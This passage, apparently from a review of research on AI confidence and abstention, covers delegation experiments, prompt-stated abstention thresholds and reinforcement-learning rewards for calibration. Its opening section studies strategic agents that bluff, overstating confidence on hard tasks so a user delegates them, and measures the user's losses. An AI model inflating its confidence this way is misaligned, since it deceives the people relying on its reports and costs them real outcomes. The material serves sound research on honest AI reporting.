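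Arghal and colleagues also calculate how much a user would lose because of the bluffing in the main experiment, compared with having an honest agent. They express the loss as a share of what an honest agent would add over having no agent. A naive user, who takes every report at face value, loses 68% of this gain on average.

In a small example, a user has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. If every agent is honest, she delegates only the easy ones and gains 0.25 on each, or 12.5 in total. If half the agents are strategic and overstate their confidence on 56% of their hard tasks, she also delegates 14 hard tasks that she should have done herself. She loses 0.45 on each of those, or 6.3 in total, which is about half the gain.

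A more sceptical user can't recover any of that loss. She may know that 14 of the 64 high reports are bluffs, but she can't tell which. High reports still succeed 70% of the time, so her best choice is to delegate all 64 tasks. The researchers call this part of the loss information destruction, and it makes up 71% of the total across their states. She could avoid the other 29% by knowing how often strategic agents bluff and acting on it.

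Scepticism helps most when bluffs are common. If every agent is strategic and only 20 of 100 tasks are easy, a bluffing rate of 56% produces about 65 high reports, and the agents succeed on only 37% of those tasks. A sceptical user would do the tasks herself and lose only what an honest agent would have saved her on the 20 easy ones. A naive user would lose about four times as much. Arghal and colleagues describe a pilot study with 180 people in which feedback on each item and a scoring rule for the user roughly halved blind acceptance of wrong recommendations.

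The experiment recorded only first-round reports, and the 68% figure assumes that every strategic agent bluffs on all its hard tasks in the second round. About two-thirds of the naive user's loss falls in that second round. In the first round, where the calculation uses the measured reports, the loss is about 46% of what an honest agent would have added. The calculation also assumes that less able agents bluff as often as able ones. When the researchers told the model that it was less able, in a test using 20 of the states and one of the other prompts, its bluffing rate fell by 11 percentage points. However, the 68% figure is based on the prompt that produced the least bluffing. The prompt with the largest loss gave a figure of 85%.

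### Does delegation track competence?

In the Confidence Game, the user decides who gets the task. Many systems leave that decision to the model, which can answer by itself or call a tool. As described earlier, *Nudgeability* found that doubtful wording in a model's reasoning made the model delegate more often, but hardly more selectively than chance.

Just before the model finished reasoning, the researchers added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". Everything before that sentence was identical, so any difference in how often the model called the tool came from the sentence. They tested nine open-weight models on two sets of multi-step questions. One set came with passages and a tool for finding the relevant one, and the other came with a web search tool.

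In all 18 combinations of model and question set, the models called the tool more often after the doubtful sentence. The median difference in delegation rate was about 21 percentage points, but it was 53 to 70 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, two bigger models that the researchers accessed through their providers.

The match between the changes and the models' competence varied. The researchers called a change of decision well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a problem it had failed alone, or away from the tool on a problem it had solved alone. On the questions with passages, Qwen3-4B's switches scored 19 points higher on this measure than the same number of random switches, while Gemma4-E2B's scored 8 points lower.

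Without any added sentence, the models' decisions to delegate were only weakly related to whether they needed help. In 17 of the 18 combinations, they called the tool more often on problems they had failed alone than on those they had solved, but the median difference was only 5.6 points.

They also kept many problems when delegating could only have helped. In one test, the prompt offered a free expert who was always correct, but the models still answered 64% to 96% of the questions with passages on their own. For the other questions, the share was mostly between 19% and 44%. The models received no fee for keeping a problem, so this looks more like misjudgement, or a habit left by training, than overstating confidence for gain.

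The experiment also has limits. The researchers used a single attempt to judge whether a model could solve a problem. They never ran the tool, so the results don't show whether calling it would have improved the answers. They also wrote the confident and doubtful sentences themselves, and a model may respond differently to doubts that arise in its own reasoning.

Even so, the results suggest that a model could keep tasks it should pass on without having any incentive to keep them. If training on human ratings made a model's reasoning sound more confident, the model would probably call its tools less often, including on problems it can't solve. It would be responding to its own wording, but an overseer who saw only that it delegated too little might suspect that it was overstating its confidence to keep tasks, and raise the threshold. The overseer would do better to compare the model's decisions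 with its success rate when it works alone.

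## Do language models follow an abstention threshold stated in the prompt?

In the Confidence Game, the user compared the model's report with her own threshold. An operator can also write the threshold into the prompt and have the model make the comparison. For example, a hospital might tell a chatbot to answer questions about drug doses only if it is more than 99% sure. If the chatbot answers too often, it may have overestimated its accuracy, or it may not have used the threshold.

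### Why put the scoring rule in the prompt?

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests rewarding only accuracy encourage models to guess, because a guess never scores worse than an abstention. OpenAI's post about the 2025 version of the argument, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real-world questions can't be answered by a model of any size. A model can abstain on those questions instead of making up answers.

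Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the scoring rule in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75. A model that always abstains therefore scores 0.75, and any other model scores

0.75 + coverage × (accuracy on the answered questions − 0.75).

A model that answers 60% of the questions, 70% of them correctly, scores 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.72, which is less than the 0.75 it would have scored by abstaining every time.

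Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on four frontier models (the most capable available). *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored below a model that always abstains. By the formula above, fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at the 75% threshold, and fewer than 90% at the 90% threshold.

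A low score doesn't prove that a model ignored the threshold. If a model estimates its chance of being right at 85% but is right only 70% of the time, it will score badly at a threshold of 75% even though it follows the rule. To find out whether a model uses the threshold, researchers have to vary it and see whether the model's decisions change.

### Do larger penalties make models abstain?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. Penalties of 1, 10 and 100 imply thresholds of 50%, 91% and 99%. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is very hard; GPQA Diamond, which covers advanced science; and GSM8K, which covers school mathematics.

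The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty was, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, counting an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough for the penalty. The table gives results for five of the ten models they tested on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. They scaled the scores to make different penalties comparable, and a model that always abstains scores 0.

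| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Wang and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the models' stated confidence is often useful but that they don't use it. The HLE results are weaker evidence than that. All ten models still scored below 0 with the threshold applied, so abstaining on every question would have raised their scores even more. When most answers are wrong and errors are penalized this heavily, almost any rule that withholds answers will raise the score, including one that withholds them at random.

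The researchers also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash made the best decision given its stated confidence 62% of the time, and GPT-5-nano 19% of the time. The higher figure is not necessarily a sign of better judgement, because an overconfident model can appear to follow the threshold without using it. For example, a model that states 95% confidence on every question and always answers will appear to follow the rule at a penalty of 10, where the threshold is 91%, and to break it at a penalty of 100.

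### Does confidence affect abstention at all?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions might match some internal estimate better than they match its stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues looked for such a link in a four-phase experiment. In the first two phases, described earlier, GPT-4o had to answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then saw the same questions with an option to decline. In the third phase, they altered Gemma 3 27B's activations, and in the fourth they put a threshold in the prompt.

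The first analysis tested how well several factors predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline. These were its confidence when it had to answer, the difficulty of the question, how closely Wikipedia articles matched it, and its topic and wording. Confidence had an effect about ten times as large as any other factor. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%, the threshold that a penalty of 3.3 points for a wrong answer would imply. The prompt urged caution but included no numbers.

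In the third phase, the researchers used activation steering, adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations while it processes a question. To get the pattern, they averaged Gemma's activations over 25 questions on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average over 25 questions on which the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference couldn't simply reflect whether it was right. They then added or subtracted the pattern while Gemma processed 500 other questions.

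| | Strongest subtraction | Strongest addition |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The experiment shows that a pattern in these activations controls abstention, but the pattern may not represent confidence alone. The researchers chose the questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the pattern could partly represent a general tendency to answer.

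Kumaran and colleagues estimate that about 67% of the effect came from a shift in probability from abstaining to answering, and about 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so the shift in probability is nearly the same thing as the change in behaviour and is weak evidence about its cause.

The accuracy figures also show that steering did little to help Gemma choose questions it would answer correctly. It answered about 60 more questions in every 100 at the other extreme than under the strongest subtraction. It was right on about half of these extra questions, only slightly less often than on those it answered under the strongest subtraction.

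### When the prompt gives a confidence threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers prompted the model to rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100 without writing the number down. If the rating was below the threshold, the model was to choose a fifth option, asking an "oracle" model for advice. The researchers raised the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

GPT-4o declined more questions as the threshold rose, and its remaining answers became more accurate. But it did not switch between answering and declining at the threshold it was given. The last column below is calculated from the researchers' fitted formula, without its small adjustment for difficulty.

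| GPT-4o's confidence | Threshold at which it should switch | Threshold at which it declined half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% |
| 100% | 100% | 82% |

GPT-4o declined to answer far too often. Moon notes that it declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

The offer of advice may explain part of this. Under the rule for deferral, a model should hand over any case that the recipient is more likely to get right. If GPT-4o treated the oracle as always correct and available without penalty, deferring was sensible at any confidence below 100%, whatever threshold the prompt gave. Another possible factor is that the confidence in the table comes from token probabilities in the first phase, and the rating that GPT-4o was supposed to make privately may have been lower.

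DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Qwen 80B also responded to the threshold, but Gemma hardly did until the researchers changed the wording. With the original prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had declined only 4% of questions in the second phase. Some models can therefore respond to a threshold when the prompt is suitably worded, but an ordinary prompt will probably work less often than these results suggest.

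### Does a reward for abstaining work better than a penalty?

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that states the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". The prompt also asks for the model's confidence and lists principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the researchers asked for the model's best guess to check whether it would have been right.

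The researchers tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of short questions, many of them about obscure people and things. The prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which implies a threshold of 70%. They then multiplied each of these numbers by 100, one at a time.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Threshold implied by the points | Errors avoided by abstaining | Right answers kept |
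|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | none (always abstain) | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty to 100 points should have made GPT-5 mini abstain on nearly every question, but its behaviour barely changed. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points had a large effect, though not large enough. An abstention was then worth 40 times as much as a right answer, so the model should always have abstained, but it still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right. It seems to have responded to the larger reward without working out when abstaining would score more points.

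Telling a model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain had very different effects on different models. On PopQA, the instruction reduced coverage from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini, from almost 100% to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 96% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B.

The request for a confidence figure helped prevent such excessive abstention. When Zong and colleagues removed it from their full prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and the model became worse at separating questions it would get wrong from those it would get right. Removing the announced points instead raised coverage to 76%, and removing the principles raised it to 68%, but in both cases a larger share of the answers were wrong.

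### The offer of "I abstain" matters more than the threshold

Moon separated the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the threshold. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon gave each checkpoint 500 short factual questions, half from PopQA and half from TriviaQA, using the rule of Kalai and colleagues. Some prompts added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain".

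| Average abstention rate | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). Without the line, the same change reduced abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at a higher threshold.

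An abstention rate of 93% leaves little room for an increase. But Moon also tested other open models, including larger ones, and four of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in the prompt. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

A model can follow the rule and still abstain equally often at all three thresholds if it estimates its chance of being right at below 50% on nearly every question. With the line in place, the final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 50%, and when forced to answer those 483, it got only 32% right.

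The decisions without the line are harder to explain this way. A model that compares a fixed estimate for each question with the threshold can't decline a question at 50% and then answer it at 90%. Across five thresholds, the checkpoints made at least one such reversal on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst checkpoint did so on 40%. The number in the prompt may have changed the model's estimate, or small changes in the text may have tipped decisions that were nearly even.

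Moon also rewrote the prompt in several ways:

| Prompt | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| The rule at 75%, after a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| An instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure | 10% |
| The rule at 75% | 20% |
| A penalty of 3 points for mistakes and 0 for "I don't know" | 24% |
| An instruction to reply "I don't know" below 75%, with the points for each outcome | 35% |
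| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule at 75%, with the line offering "I abstain" | 91% |

Six of the seven prompts imply the same threshold, yet their abstention rates ranged from 9% to 91%. The seventh has no threshold and produced more abstention than five of the other six. An operator who saw abstention jump after adding both a threshold and an "I abstain" option could easily credit the threshold for an increase caused by the option.

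The rates also depend on what counts as abstaining. Another language model graded the replies and counted some as abstentions because they gave no real answer, though they didn't openly decline. Without the added line, 7.7% of all replies were of this kind, while 12.7% declined in the first sentence. A grader that looked only for phrases such as "I don't know" would have found much less abstention.

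### What if the model is given its chance of being right?

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it has no good estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, or because it doesn't compare its estimate with the threshold. Moon tested the comparison separately by supplying the probability. For each of 50 questions, the prompt included the model's own earlier answer, the probability that it was correct, the abstention rule, and a choice between giving that answer and abstaining.

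If the stated chance is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%, so raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should lower its probability of giving the answer from 1 to 0. If the stated chance is 40% or 95%, the same increase should change nothing. Moon took the average drop in this probability where the decision should switch and subtracted the average drop where it should stay the same. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0.

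The 12 checkpoints scored 0.037 on average. A score of 1 is hard to reach, because a model that changed its decision gradually around the correct thresholds might score only 0.22. But 0.037 is low even compared with 0.22.

Some of the models may not have fully relied on the probability they were given. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability, so the test didn't fully remove their uncertainty about p. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability and still hardly responded to the threshold, which makes it more likely that it failed to compare the two. When the prompt gave only the numbers, without the question or answer, the models did somewhat better, and their average score rose to 0.182.

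Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 (also 14 billion parameters), did much better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. Yet when they had to decide whether to abstain on their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. A model can therefore have some ability to compare two numbers in a prompt but not use it when the prompt doesn't give the probability.

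### Applying the threshold outside the model

An operator can have ordinary software, instead of the model, compare the model's confidence with the threshold. Moon first made each model answer every question, then asked it in a new prompt whether its answer was correct. Moon used the probability that the model gave to "True" as the confidence score.

These raw scores were far too high, so Moon recalibrated them on questions with known answers. The software then withheld every answer that scored below the threshold, so raising the threshold can never increase coverage. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. Gains are relative to always abstaining.

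| Threshold | Coverage: line / software | Accuracy when answering: line / software | Gain: line / software | Gain with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.025 / 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 75% | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.008 / 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 90% | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / 0.001 | 0.047 |

At a threshold of 50%, the software did clearly better than the model's own decisions, mainly because it answered more questions. When Moon compared the two methods at equal numbers of answers, the confidence score was not clearly better at picking out the correct ones. At 75%, the difference in gain was too small to be sure of, and at 90% both methods scored almost the same as always abstaining.

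Zong and colleagues made a similar comparison using the model's stated confidence. They kept its highest-confidence answers, matching the number it gave under their own prompt. With GPT-5 mini, 32.3% of the answers selected by confidence were wrong, compared with 35.5% of those given under the prompt. With Llama 3 8B, 57.1% of the answers selected by confidence were wrong, compared with 51.5% under the prompt. An external threshold lets the operator control how many questions the model answers, but the answers it selects aren't always more accurate than those given under a prompt.

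Recalibration can fail when the questions change, as can the held-out thresholds discussed earlier. Moon calibrated the scores on TriviaQA and applied the same calibration to PopQA with a threshold of 75%. The system then answered 29% of the questions and scored 0.071 lower than it would have by always abstaining.

Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA had the opposite effect, making the software too cautious. It still beat the "I abstain" line by 0.104 at a 50% threshold, but there was no clear difference at 75%. An operator unsure whether the calibration questions resemble the real ones would therefore do better to calibrate on the harder set.

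The method also needs a fair amount of data. In a separate test on OLMo 3 with a threshold of 75%, recalibration on 100 labelled questions left the score below that of always abstaining. With 200 questions, the score was slightly above that level, and using all 2,540 raised it only a little further.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Model size probably explains some of the difference. The four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more at higher thresholds. On SimpleQA Verified, another set of factual questions, Moon detected no increase in abstention between the 75% and 90% thresholds for the released versions of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. In three model families, the larger model also responded more when the prompt supplied the probability.

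But size alone can't explain the results. Kumaran and colleagues found that models from the DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next families responded to a threshold, while Wang and colleagues found almost no response to penalties in later or reasoning versions of the same families. Kumaran's prompt gave the threshold as a percentage, described the comparison step by step and made declining one of five numbered options. In Wang's study, the model had to work out the threshold from a penalty. This difference could matter a great deal, since wording changed the results so much for Gemma and for the models in Moon's study. Running both prompts on one model with the same questions would test whether it does.

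The choice of thresholds may matter too. Kumaran and colleagues included thresholds of 0% and 100%, which amount to telling the model to always answer or never answer. A model could follow those instructions without estimating any probability, and its abstention rate would still rise with the threshold overall. Moon's comparison between 50% and 90% is harder to pass without estimating probabilities.

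The results on rewards also seem to conflict. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, a higher threshold comes with a higher reward for abstaining, yet the reward had little effect on the models in Moon's study. Moon suggests that the presence of a reward may matter more than its size. GPT-5 mini's response to a reward of 40 points shows that size can matter when the change is extreme, but no reward in Moon's prompts exceeded the value of a right answer.

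Finally, a model can score well without following the threshold. OLMo 2 32B did clearly better than always abstaining at a threshold of 75%, but it abstained on 40% of questions at a threshold of 50% and on 37% at a threshold of 90%. It happened to abstain often enough, on the right questions, to do well at 75%, so an operator who needed a threshold of 90% would learn little from that score.

Most of the models in these studies are small or date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may follow thresholds better. An operator can test a model by asking it the same questions at several thresholds.

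### Answering too often is not the same as inflating confidence

Suppose the scan-reading model estimates a 60% chance that a finding is correct, and its prompt tells it to report findings only above 75%. If it ignores the threshold, it may report the finding and still state its confidence as 60%. If it inflates its confidence to get the finding accepted, it will state a number above 75%. A hospital that compared the stated number with the threshold would catch only the first error.

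The results of Wang and colleagues look more like the first case. If their models had raised their stated confidence to justify answering, that confidence should have risen with the penalty, but it stayed about the same. The models might still inflate their confidence if the stated number decided whether they could answer, which it didn't in this experiment.

The models in Moon's study were very overconfident even when the prompt set no threshold. The released versions of the four models were told never to abstain, and after answering, they stated at least 90% confidence on 64% to 99% of their answers. Across the 12 checkpoints, only 35% to 61% of the answers were right. Stating high confidence brought no benefit at that point, so errors in estimating confidence or the effects of training are more likely explanations than deliberate inflation.

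Some evidence suggests that training contributed. In all four models, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose during preference optimization, the stage at which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. It rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Moon measured overconfidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the options, so the rise does not just reflect a more confident tone.

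## Can training make a model abstain when it should?

A developer who can't get a model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt can try to teach it when to abstain. Developers often use reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, but they reward a right answer with 1 and anything else with 0, which trains the model never to abstain.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward eliminates abstention

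Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of being right whenever it answers a certain question, but it sometimes abstains. One common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model responds to the question several times. Say it gives three right answers and two wrong ones, and abstains three times.
2. The training software gives each right answer 1 and everything else 0, for an average of 0.375.
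3. The software subtracts the average from each reward. The result, called the advantage, is 0.625 for a right answer and −0.375 for a wrong answer or an abstention. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which matters later.)
4. The software adjusts the model to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The five answers have an average advantage of 0.225, compared with −0.375 for abstaining, so the model abstains less often after each round. The same thing happens more slowly at p = 0.05, because answering still earns 0.05 on average and abstaining earns nothing. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the question. But the same network handles every question, so a habit of answering learned on other questions probably carries over to this one.

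*TruthRL* (2025) reports that abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under this reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports a similar result: a model trained this way on competition mathematics abstained on 0.08% of attempts.

### Penalizing wrong answers

The simplest remedy is to use the test score from earlier as the training reward, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of k for a wrong answer. At p = 0.6, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4k on average. With k = 1 this is 0.2, so the model should answer, and with k = 2 it is −0.2, so the model should abstain. In the group of eight responses above, setting k = 2 gives abstaining an advantage of 0.125 and answering an average advantage of −0.075, so training makes abstention more common.

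Mohamadi and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, each with a different penalty. They trained the copies on difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and tested each one on 2,538 others.

| Penalty | Implied threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
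| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 9 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 7.6 |

The last column, calculated from their results, helps check whether the models abstain at the right point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 should add abstentions only on problems the models have an 83% to 91% chance of getting right, so they should lose between 5 and 10 right answers for each error avoided. They lost 7.6. The figures in the other rows also fall between their own penalty and the one above, except at the penalty of 2, where the number of wrong answers hardly changed and a small difference between training runs could explain the result.

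The models also abstained on the right problems. The copy trained without a penalty got 34% right on the problems that the penalty-1 copy declined, compared with 88% overall. These results may look slightly better than they should, because the researchers used the same 2,538 problems to decide which version of each copy to keep.

In a second experiment, the gain carried over to a different set of questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on short medical exam questions from MedMCQA and tested it on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient at length. With no penalty, the model answered every question and was right 52.5% of the time. With a penalty of 2, it answered 26% of the questions and was right on 72.8% of those. With a penalty of 5, it answered 5.6% and was right on 85.7%. With either penalty, its accuracy when answering was only one to three points lower than on new questions from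 MedMCQA.

### Collapse into abstention

With a penalty of 10, the medical model abstained on more than 99% of questions. That may have been close to the best policy, since the implied threshold is 91% and none of the medical models was right on more than 87% of its answers.

In one set of logic puzzles, each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out which. A copy of Qwen3-1.7B trained with a penalty of 20 for wrong answers ended up abstaining on every puzzle, for a score of 0. This was clearly a mistake, because a copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored 0.56 per puzzle under the penalty of 20. That second copy was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered, but even it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at one point in training, before the rate fell to about 10%.

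A model that has nearly stopped answering is hard to retrain because it produces almost nothing to reward. If it answers a question 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains an answer only about 8% of the time. In the other groups, every reward and every advantage is 0.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies this problem with a mixture of questions, including some that a 7-billion-parameter model usually got wrong. The model stopped answering even the questions it had shown it could answer reliably enough, and it recovered only late in training. In a matched run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the questions it usually got wrong, and the model came to answer all the questions it was good at. It had apparently learned to abstain on the hard questions and then did the same on the easy ones. As the paper's title indicates, abstention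 can also disable the KL penalty, which developers often add to keep a model close to its original behaviour.

### One model for every threshold

Training a separate model for each penalty is impractical if users want different thresholds. An alternative is to train one model on varying thresholds, stating each threshold in the prompt and setting the penalty to match.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. The model abstained about equally often whatever threshold it was given, and it abstained too much even at 0%, where it should always answer. Mohamadi and colleagues' single model abstained more as the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. A model trained with a constant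 penalty of 3.6, the average of the penalties they used, did slightly better, so the single model had probably learned to behave as if the penalty were always about average.

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of the right decision at two thresholds, but the model didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen. When trained on four thresholds, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions didn't match the rule it was trained on.

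*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure in Wu's experiment to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains five abstentions and three wrong answers. A wrong answer scores −1 at a threshold of 50% and −9 at 90%, so training should push the model towards abstaining much more strongly at 90%. But after the division, an abstention has an advantage of 0.77 and a wrong answer −1.29 at both thresholds. The size of the penalty affects training only if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

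He and colleagues therefore left out the division. The penalty then grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so a few cases with high thresholds can dominate training. To prevent this, they multiply all the rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ, raising b from 0 to 1 during training. When b reaches 1, the penalty at a threshold of 90% has fallen from 9 to 0.9 and the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.1. Because both shrink by the same factor, the model should still answer exactly when p is above t.

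They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 questions, half mathematics and half general knowledge, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, abstention increased from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. When they repeated Wu's method, the model again behaved nearly the same at every threshold.

This shows that one model can learn to respond to a stated threshold, though it doesn't yet meet it. A user who asks for 90% accuracy gets about 81% on average. The explanation is also incomplete, because Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that already omits the division, and their single model still responded weakly. The largest penalties may have dominated its training.

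### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can instead train the model to state its confidence accurately and apply the threshold afterwards. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) does this with the logarithmic score. After answering, the model states a confidence r and receives log r if the answer was right and log(1 − r) if it was wrong. If the answer has probability p = 0.6 of being right, reporting 0.6 gives an average reward of −0.67, while overstating the confidence as 0.9 gives −0.98.

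The score applies to an answer the model has already given. If the same reward also trained the answers, the model could earn the highest possible score, 0, by giving an answer sure to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) solves this by adding a reward for being right to the Brier score. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

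y − (r − y)².

The expected Brier penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown earlier. Subtracting it from p, the expected reward for being right, leaves

expected reward = p² − (r − p)².

Whatever answer the model gives, its best report is r = p, which earns p². Since p² rises with p, the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. At p = 0.6, an honest report earns 0.36 and a report of 0.9 earns 0.27. Switching to an answer with a 0.3 chance of being right would earn at most 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer at most 0.

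The logarithmic score can't replace the Brier score here. At p = 0.6, an honest report would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* shows that other proper scores can work if their penalties are limited and the reward for being right is large enough.

Wu and colleagues derive the same reward differently. The model states a confidence r, the software draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, and the answer counts only if r is at least t. Otherwise the model abstains. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so answering has the higher expected reward exactly when p, the probability of being right, is above t. Averaged over all thresholds, the reward is y − (r − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model therefore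 learns from every threshold at once without seeing any of them in the prompt.

They report that, on a hard mathematics test, this kind of training let Qwen3-4B improve its ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. Each gain is relative to the same model answering every question, so GPT-5 could still make fewer errors. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the mathematics-trained Qwen3-4B had a calibration error similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered far fewer questions correctly.

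### Accurate on average but poor at separating cases

A threshold can be useless even when a model is well calibrated, as with the earlier model that states 70% on every scan. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, found something close to this in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotPotQA, where each question requires combining facts from several passages and the passages provided may lack some of those facts. The model trained with the correctness-plus-Brier reward had a calibration error of 5 percentage points, compared with 56 under the right-or-wrong reward. But on a set of questions chosen so that differences in accuracy couldn't affect the comparison, that model's average confidence was 45% when it was right and 39% when it was wrong.

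The same reward did better on mathematics. Mohamadi and colleagues used it to train a model on MATH, then applied the threshold implied by each penalty to the model's stated confidence. With a penalty of 1, the results were close to those of the copy trained for that penalty. With a penalty of 10, the model answered 42.7% of the problems correctly and 2.6% incorrectly, while the copy trained for that penalty answered 62.9% correctly and 2.8% incorrectly.

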